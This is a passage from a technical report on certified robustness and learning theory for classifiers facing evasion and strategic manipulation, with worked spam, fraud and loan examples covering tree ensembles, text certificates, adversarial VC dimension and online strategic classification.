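The attacker must then decide how to divide a limited number of changes among the trees, which is a knapsack problem like the one the spammer faces in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Suppose changing one feature moves one tree's score by 0.2 and changing two moves it by 0.6, while changing one feature moves another tree's score by 0.3. Two changes can move the total by at most 0.6, so a decision with a margin of 0.7 is safe against them. Three changes can move the total by 0.9, which is enough to reverse the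 decision.

A table like the spammer's solves the problem exactly, in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the budget. This is pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that it depends on the size of the budget rather than the number of digits needed to write it. The method is fast when these numbers are small, but Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for these ensembles under L0, L1 and L2 limits. Their verifier was up to a hundred times faster than existing ones on ordinary ensembles. However, the training algorithm has to reject thresholds too close to earlier ones and may run out of useful splits.

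### Inputs close to the test set

A certificate applies to one input, so a model's measured robustness depends on which inputs are in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara and colleagues show a decision tree with a robustness of 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another, although the two sets are almost the same and equally representative. They propose a stricter measure called resilience. A model is resilient on an input if it is robust there and its decision is also stable on every input within a chosen distance. The tree's resilience is 0.4 on both test sets.

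Suppose a bank blocks payments that score above 6, and a fraudster can lower any score by 3. The bank's decision on a fraudulent payment scoring 9.1 is robust, but a similar payment scoring 8.9 could get through. If the scores of similar payments can differ by up to 0.5 points, only fraudulent payments scoring above 9.5 count as resilient.

Calzavara and colleagues analyse the trees in advance to find regions where no permitted manipulation changes the decision. They then check whether an input's whole neighbourhood lies inside one of these regions, because its infinitely many neighbours can't be checked one by one. The analysis may miss some stable regions, so it gives a lower bound on resilience. Resilience doesn't require the neighbours to be classified correctly, since their true labels are unknown.

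### Certified edits to text

Some certificates for text hold even if an attacker changes every word, as long as each replacement is on a list of near-synonyms. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) train networks with penalties on how steeply the output can change and how quickly that steepness can vary. They report certified accuracy of 90.7% on questions from Yahoo, about 23 points above a method that penalises only steepness. A limit on steepness that holds everywhere already limits the total change, so the improvement probably comes from training rather than a tighter bound. The certificate doesn't cover a spammer who substitutes a word outside the list or inserts an extra word.

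Other certificates cover a limited number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) counts the characters that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. It calculates the most that one edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes, and divides the actual gap by this number. If the correct topic of a news story leads by 2.5 and one edit changes the lead by at most 1, the decision withstands two edits. The distance formula for linear classifiers follows the same reasoning. The method takes a single run of the model, but it works only for convolutional networks and certifies only 38.80% of stories in the AG-News dataset against one edit and 13.93% against two.

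Methods based on random deletion can certify larger networks. They make many copies of a text, delete words at random from each, and take a vote among the network's decisions on the copies. This protects against inserted words because the deletion usually removes them. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, all r inserted words disappear from a share 0.9^r of the copies, and those copies look like copies of the original. A decision that had 95% of the vote on the original text therefore keeps at least 0.95 × 0.9^r. This is 50.5% for six insertions, still a majority, but 45.4% for seven, which no longer guarantees one. Similar bounds cover deletions and substitutions.

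Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 50 in a 500-word email but only about two in a 20-word one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. On four datasets, including one of spam, this raised the mean certified number of edits by more than 50% on average and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most two points. Each text still required 5,000 runs of the model. *CluCERT* (2025) also takes a vote over altered copies, but it replaces some words with similar ones instead of deleting them.

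Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026) reduce this computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They run the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred sample inputs and use the results to set a confidence threshold. The system approves a new input if the model's confidence on one randomly altered copy exceeds the threshold. The table shows the percentage of AG-News stories that each method classified correctly and certified or approved against a given number of inserted tokens (words or parts of words).

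| Inserted tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 91.0 | 84.7 | 75.2 | 60.3 | 38.2 | 14.5 |
| One-copy test | 92.0 | 66.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

The threshold ensures that, on average, the system approves a changed decision for at most 5% of inputs. This limit holds only if the attacker doesn't control which original inputs arrive. Spammers write their own messages, so they could send more of the kind that gets through. Even the full certificate covers only 14.5% of stories at five insertions, while the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' first scenario could add 20 words.

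### From a count to a price

A certificate for a given number of changes can be converted to one for a dollar budget if the defender knows the lowest price of a change. If every change costs at least m, an attacker with budget B can make at most B/m changes, rounded down. With 30 dollars and prices of 8 dollars or more, an attacker can make at most three changes, so a certificate for three changes covers the whole budget.

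Dividing the budget by the lowest price can give far too high a count of possible changes when prices vary. Suppose a fraudster has 30 dollars, and one feature costs 1 dollar to change while the others cost 12 dollars each. Division gives 30 changes, but the fraudster can change only three features, the cheap one and two others, for 25 dollars. If one payment covers any change to a feature, the defender can find the right count by adding up prices from the cheapest until the next one would exceed the budget. Division is accurate for a spammer who can keep inserting words at the same low price.

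Even the correct count of three is conservative, because the certificate covers changes to any three features. If the three most influential features cost 12 dollars each to change, changing all of them would cost 36 dollars, which is more than the fraudster has.

A defender who partitions the features can reduce this waste by grouping them by price. Suppose ten features cost 1 dollar each to change and the rest cost 12. An attacker with 30 dollars can reach 11 models if the cheap features are in ten different groups, but only three if they are all in one group. The bank then makes little use of the cheap features, since they influence only one vote.

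Calzavara and colleagues apply the knapsack method for tree ensembles only to norms. Its table also works with prices in place of counts if the trees share no features and each feature has a fixed price in whole dollars.

### Verifying a priced budget directly

Calzavara and colleagues built a tool called TreeCert for attackers described by priced rewriting rules. It converts the decision tree and the attacker into a computer program and uses standard program analysis to find which leaves the attacker might reach. In their example with rules costing 5 and 4 and a budget of 10, the analysis derives the condition

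> 5 × uses of the first rule + 4 × uses of the second ≤ 10.

It combines this condition with the largest change each use can make to a feature. If every leaf the attacker might reach gives the correct answer, the decision is certified.

The table compares TreeCert's upper bound on the error rate with the exact rate, which Calzavara and colleagues found by enumerating representative attacks. All figures are percentages.

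| Dataset and budget | Error without attack | Exact error under attack | TreeCert's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, 20 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Census incomes, 80 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| House prices, 40 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Wine quality, 60 | 24 | 38 | 40 |

A count certificate would be much less informative on the census data. The attacker can alter only four features, and the lowest cost of any rule is 5, so a budget of 80 is enough to change all four. The certificate would therefore have to allow all four to take any value. Under the actual rules, adding one hour to a person's working week costs 10, so the attacker can add at most eight hours.

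TreeCert always finished in less than an hour. On the census data, the time enumeration took roughly tripled with each increase of 20 in the budget, and exceeded 12 hours at a budget of 100. TreeCert handles only single trees. Calzavara and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to ensembles, but leave open how precise and fast the extension would be.

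## What can be learned when inputs will be manipulated

A certificate covers one input to a trained model. Learning theory deals with an earlier stage, when the defender has only past examples and wants to train a model that will withstand manipulation of new inputs. For chosen tolerances ε and δ, the sample complexity is the number of examples needed to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in its class, whatever the distribution of the data.

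Sample complexity depends mainly on how flexible the class of classifiers is, and the usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a group of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible way of dividing the group into accepted and rejected inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class can shatter. Cut-offs on a credit score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can accept the lower-scoring of two applicants and reject the other. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1. Without manipulation, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

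### How an attacker changes the VC dimension

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, treat the attack as part of the classifier. For each original input, the classifier either accepts every version the attacker can reach, rejects every version, or accepts some and rejects others. In the last case the attacker can always get the wrong answer, so the classifier counts as wrong whatever the true label is. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest group of labelled inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If this dimension is D, then

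> examples needed ≤ C × [D log(D/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε²,

where C is a constant. The bound holds for any feasible sets, so it covers priced budgets as well as norms. But someone still has to work out D for each class and attacker.

For linear classifiers and norm-bounded attacks, D is d + 1, as it is without attacks. This follows from the distance formula in the bank example. If the designer scales the weights so that their dual norm is 1, the gap between an input's score and the threshold equals the input's distance from the boundary. An attack of length ε then reduces every input's margin by the same amount, which doesn't let linear classifiers produce more patterns.

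The proof requires a feasible set that is convex, symmetric and the same around every input. A budget with a fixed cost per unit of change to each feature meets these conditions because it is a weighted L1 limit. The conditions fail under an L0 limit, when increases and decreases have different costs, or when features cannot go below zero.

D can also be smaller than the VC dimension. If an attacker can move a feature any distance in either direction at no cost, a robust classifier has to ignore that feature, and D falls by one. If three of 33 features can be moved this way, D is 31 instead of 34.

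For other classes, D can be much larger. Suppose each classifier accepts exactly one point on a grid of whole numbers. No classifier accepts two points, so the VC dimension is 1. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 1, and consider the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both of which the classifier should reject.

| Point the classifier accepts | Attacker succeeds from (−1, 1) | Attacker succeeds from (1, −1) |
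|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

The four classifiers produce all four patterns, so D is at least 2. With d coordinates, the same construction gives at least d.

### Learning with a vote

Cullina and colleagues' bound applies to a learner that picks the classifier in its class with the fewest errors on manipulated training examples, which is what adversarial training tries to do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this approach can fail even with unlimited data, but that an improper learner, which may produce a classifier outside the class, always works if the VC dimension is finite.

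A simplified version of their counterexample uses spam filters. Suppose every message in the data is spam, and each filter blocks everything except its own list of disguised versions of some of those messages. No two lists overlap, so any given message gets past at most one filter, and the VC dimension is at most 1. A learner that has to choose one filter can check it against the training messages, but the filter may still let through disguised versions of messages the learner hasn't seen. Montasser and colleagues show that for any number of training examples, there is a class of such filters and a set of data on which some filter is perfectly robust, yet the learner has at least a one in seven chance of choosing a filter that attackers can evade on more than an eighth of inputs. A majority vote among any three of the filters would block everything.

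Their general method builds such a vote:

1. Train a classifier to withstand every permitted change to a small subset of the examples.
2. Give more weight to the altered examples it gets wrong, and train another classifier on a subset chosen to handle them.
3. Repeat until at least five ninths of the classifiers are right on every altered training example, then take a majority vote.

The guarantee holds for any feasible sets, even ones that differ from one input to the next, so it covers every cost function and budget in this report. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but for linear classifiers it grows only roughly as the square of the number of features. If the attacker can choose among at most k versions of each input, another bound grows roughly as the VC dimension times log k, so doubling k increases it only slightly. The classifiers may still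 be hard to compute.

The counterexample may also be unusual. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a learner can stay within its class if the regions where attackers can flip a decision also have a finite VC dimension, and suggests that this holds for most natural classes.

### Why a few flips can be enough

Enough examples guarantee a classifier close to the best in its class, but even the best may be easy to evade. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that this weakness is unavoidable for some kinds of data. When inputs have many independent features, almost every input is close to any region that contains a reasonable share of all inputs, including the region where the classifier makes mistakes.

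Suppose inputs have 10,000 yes-or-no features, each the result of an independent fair coin toss, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Let f(x) be the smallest number of flips that turns x into an input the classifier gets wrong. Flipping one feature of x changes f by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far f strays from its average, a:

> probability that f(x) ≤ a − b is at most e^(−2b²/n),

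and the same limit applies to f(x) ≥ a + b. The calculation takes two steps:

1. On 1% of inputs, f is zero. Setting b equal to a gives 0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/n), so a is at most √(n × ln(100)/2), which is 151.7 for n = 10,000.
2. Setting b to 151.7 in the upper limit shows that at most 1% of inputs need a + 151.7 flips or more.

For 99% of inputs, then, about 304 flips, or 3% of the features, are enough, whatever the type of classifier. Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little. Lowering the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of flips only to about 415.

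The number of flips grows with the square root of the number of features. With 100 features it is about 30, or 30% of the features, so the argument matters much less for a loan application than for a long email. A more general form of McDiarmid's inequality lets features have different prices by replacing n with the sum of the squared prices. If half of the 10,000 features cost $1 to flip and half cost $10, the bound is about $2,160. If any feature has an infinite price, the bound is infinite and therefore uninformative.

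The argument only proves that suitable flips exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time, as long as the classifier's original error rate isn't negligible.

Two assumptions limit what this means for real attacks. The first is that the features are independent, but words in an email tend to occur together, and a payment's running totals depend on one another. In the extreme case where all 10,000 features copy a single coin toss, the only possible inputs are all yes and all no, which are 10,000 flips apart. The second is that Mahloujifar and colleagues judge the classifier against the true label of the changed input. If a spam filter's only mistakes are genuine emails that it blocks, 304 flips may turn a spam message into one of those emails, which is no use to a spammer. Their theorem also applies to a narrower target,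 such as spam that the filter misses, but after 304 changes the message may advertise a different product from the spammer's.

### Numerical features and L0 attacks

When features are numbers, the form of the classifier can matter a great deal under an L0 limit. Suppose, for example, that the data come from a Gaussian mixture, in which each class follows its own bell curve. There are 10,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and each has an average of 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other.

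Without an attack, the best classifier adds up all the features and checks whether the total is positive. It is wrong on fewer than one in a million inputs. But the total is usually only about 500 above or below zero, so an attacker who sets a single feature to an extreme value can reverse almost any decision.

A classifier can instead give each feature one vote, according to its sign. About 52% of the votes are correct, so the correct class leads by 399 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 100. As with feature partitioning, each changed feature reduces the lead by at most 2. The error rate is about 2% with 100 changes and about 50% with 200. The vote therefore fails at a budget on the order of √n, which is 100 here.

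The choice of norm also affects how much data a learner needs. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and others on Gaussian mixtures under L-infinity attacks. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning doesn't depend on the number of features, d, but the number needed for robust learning grows at least as fast as √d / log d.

### The log n threshold

A learner can have too little data to find a robust classifier at budgets far below √n, even when a perfect one exists. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study monotone conjunctions, which accept an input only if it has every feature on a list. Like Mahloujifar and colleagues, they judge a classifier against the true label of the changed input, so the true rule is always perfectly robust.

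Suppose an attacker can flip 10 features, and an input satisfies the true rule only if it has all 20 features on a particular list. If the features are independent coin tosses, only about one input in a million satisfies the rule, so a learner with a few thousand examples will probably see none that does. It then can't tell this rule from one with a completely different list of 20. But a typical input already has about half of the required features, so the attacker can make 59% of inputs satisfy the true rule with 10 flips or fewer. The two rules disagree on nearly all of the resulting inputs, so any classifier the learner chooses will be wrong about many of them under at least one of the rules.

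Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that the number of examples a learner needs grows at least exponentially with the number of features an attacker can flip. With n features, if the attacker is limited to about log n flips, the number of examples needed stays polynomial in n, which theorists count as efficient. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no efficient learner exists.

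Learning is possible below the threshold because inputs satisfy a short list often enough for the learner to identify it from examples, and the attacker can't make a typical input satisfy a long list, since the input lacks too many of the listed features. The 2022 paper extends the result to decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules whose conditions each involve at most a fixed number of features.

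The threshold describes only how the requirement grows, so efficient learning in this sense may still be impractical. For lists under coin-toss data, the proof relies on making certain ordinary errors rarer than one in n⁴, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, these errors must be rarer than one in 10¹⁶ for the proof to apply.

The positive results also assume that flipping one feature never changes an input's probability by more than a constant factor. Gourdeau and colleagues show that without such an assumption, every non-trivial class is unlearnable even when manipulation is limited to one flip. Suppose everyone in a bank's records either has both a phone contract and a bank card or has neither, and the true rule depends on only one of the two. A learner cannot tell which one from any number of these records, but changing either feature alone produces an applicant on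 whom the two possible rules disagree.

This doesn't contradict Montasser and colleagues, who judge a changed input by its original label. Their definition suits fraud, while the stricter one suits real improvement, such as an applicant finding a job.

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, lets the learner ask for the true labels of inputs near its training examples, and finds that the exponential growth remains. A stronger kind of query checks whether the classifier agrees with the truth everywhere within a certain distance of an example, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. With these queries, learning without assumptions about the data becomes possible if the distance equals the attacker's budget, but remains impossible for many classes if the distance is any smaller.

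### When people's costs and wishes differ

Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic VC dimension for people who manipulate their features to get the decision they want. It is the size of the largest group on which a class of classifiers can produce every pattern of decisions after everyone has responded to the classifier. It equals the adversarial VC dimension when everyone's preference is equally strong, whichever decision they prefer. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the strategic VC dimension. This bound holds for any cost function, but d depends heavily on the costs.

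| Cost of changes | Classifiers | Strategic VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Any class | At most 2, if nobody is indifferent |
| One norm, the same for everyone | Linear, d features | d + 1 |
| One distance measure, with preferences of different strengths | Each accepts a single point | Can be any number, although the VC dimension is 1 |
| A different norm for each person | Linear, two features | Can be infinite |

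The last row is the most troubling, since people's costs do vary. Suppose ten applicants have almost identical features. There are 1,024 possible combinations of acceptances and rejections, and the proof assigns each combination its own point on a circle around the group. Each applicant's costs let them reach the points for the combinations in which they are accepted, but not the others. A line that separates one of these points from the rest then accepts exactly the applicants who are accepted in that combination. The same construction works for any number of applicants, so a bank can't use what it learns about some of them to predict anything about the rest.

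Learning would still be possible against an adversary with equally irregular costs, because the voting method of Montasser and colleagues works for any feasible sets. The two settings differ because a qualified applicant may have to change their input to get the right decision, while a defender facing an adversary wants the same decision on every version of an input.

Computation is a separate problem. Sundaram and colleagues show that, even when a perfect linear classifier exists, finding one that fits the training data is NP-hard for arbitrary preferences. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the same norm measures everyone's manipulation cost and every unqualified applicant wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified one. The second condition holds, for example, when a bank's loans are worth the same to every applicant.

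### Manipulation graphs

Limiting the number of moves open to each person avoids the infinite case. A manipulation graph has a node for every possible set of features and an arrow from x to x' if the cost of moving from x to x' is no more than the gain. Any cost function and gain define such a graph, so these graphs can represent fixed fees, joint discounts and one-way changes. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove that if each node has at most k outgoing arrows, every class that is learnable without manipulation is also learnable with it.

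If the bank knows the graph, it needs more examples by a factor of about log k, and for some classes this increase is unavoidable. Suppose there are two applicants, each with four private options, and four classifiers:

| Classifier | Accepts for applicant 1 | Accepts for applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | nothing |
| B | nothing | option 2 |
| C | option 3 | nothing |
| D | option 4 | option 4 |

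Before manipulation, the VC dimension is 1. Once the two applicants respond, the four classifiers produce all four combinations of acceptance and rejection, so the dimension becomes 2. With ten applicants who each have 1,024 options, the same design gives a dimension of 10.

A bank that has no data on people's true features can collect it by accepting every applicant for a while, because nobody then has a reason to manipulate their features. This would be expensive for a lender.

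The bank may also have only a list of candidate graphs, so it has to work out which moves exist rather than deal with a range of possible prices. In the method of Cohen and colleagues, the bank sees an applicant's true features, then announces that it will accept any other features. The applicant moves to a randomly chosen option, which reveals one arrow. After enough applicants, the bank looks for a candidate graph that contains every arrow it has seen and for which some classifier makes no mistakes on the data. If several graphs qualify, it picks the one that gives applicants the fewest options. Without this rule, it might choose a graph with many arrows that don't exist.

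The number of extra examples is roughly k times the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by ε. With 1,000 candidates and k = 10, this is about 69/ε, ignoring constants. Cohen and colleagues prove that some dependence on the logarithm is unavoidable. The guarantee holds only if the true graph is on the list. Otherwise, their method can guarantee only that the error is at most about k times the best available.

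### Learning from one applicant at a time

In online learning, the bank updates its classifier after each applicant and tries to limit its total mistakes, even if applicants arrive in the worst possible order. Without manipulation, if some classifier in the class is always right, the lowest limit the bank can guarantee is the class's Littlestone dimension. Cohen and colleagues show that manipulation multiplies this limit by about log k if the bank sees each applicant's true features before choosing a classifier. If the bank sees only the submitted features and doesn't randomise, the factor is about k.

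For example, suppose a bank accepts one of 100 kinds of document as evidence of income, and unqualified applicants can forge all of them except one. Whenever the bank picks a forgeable kind, it mistakenly accepts an unqualified applicant and rules out only that kind, so it may make 99 mistakes before finding the right one. Rejecting everybody would avoid these mistakes, but the full proof includes qualified applicants, whom this would wrongly turn away.

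Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, examine whether choosing classifiers at random helps. Their learner for a finite class keeps a list of the classifiers that could still be perfect. It usually picks one at random, but occasionally accepts everyone, which reveals the applicant's true features and lets it remove every classifier that would have been wrong. A random pick is fairly safe when few of the remaining classifiers would be wrong, and when many would be, accepting everyone removes them all at once.

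A more elaborate version for infinite classes makes about √(T × L × log k) mistakes over T applicants. With L = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 20 mistakes over 400 applicants, whereas a learner that doesn't randomise can make as many as 100. The advantage disappears by 10,000 applicants. Hutton and colleagues prove that over such long periods, no randomised learner can make substantially fewer than k × L mistakes in the worst case.

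When no classifier in the class is perfect, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed classifier. Hutton and colleagues reduce the expected regret over T applicants from about T^(3/4) to about √T, the same rate as without manipulation. For 10,000 applicants, that is 100 extra mistakes instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They do this partly by learning from rejections. A rejected applicant had no available manipulation that would have got them accepted, so they submitted their true features.

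The improvement requires an improper learner, because the rule that accepts everyone may not be in the class. A learner restricted to the class can have additional regret proportional to the number of classifiers in it.

Before the applicant responds, the bank must also announce which classifier it has drawn. If applicants know only the probabilities, regret can grow in proportion to T. The bank must also know the manipulation graph. Hutton and colleagues cite work by Shao and others showing that when the bank doesn't know which manipulations are possible, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of classifiers.
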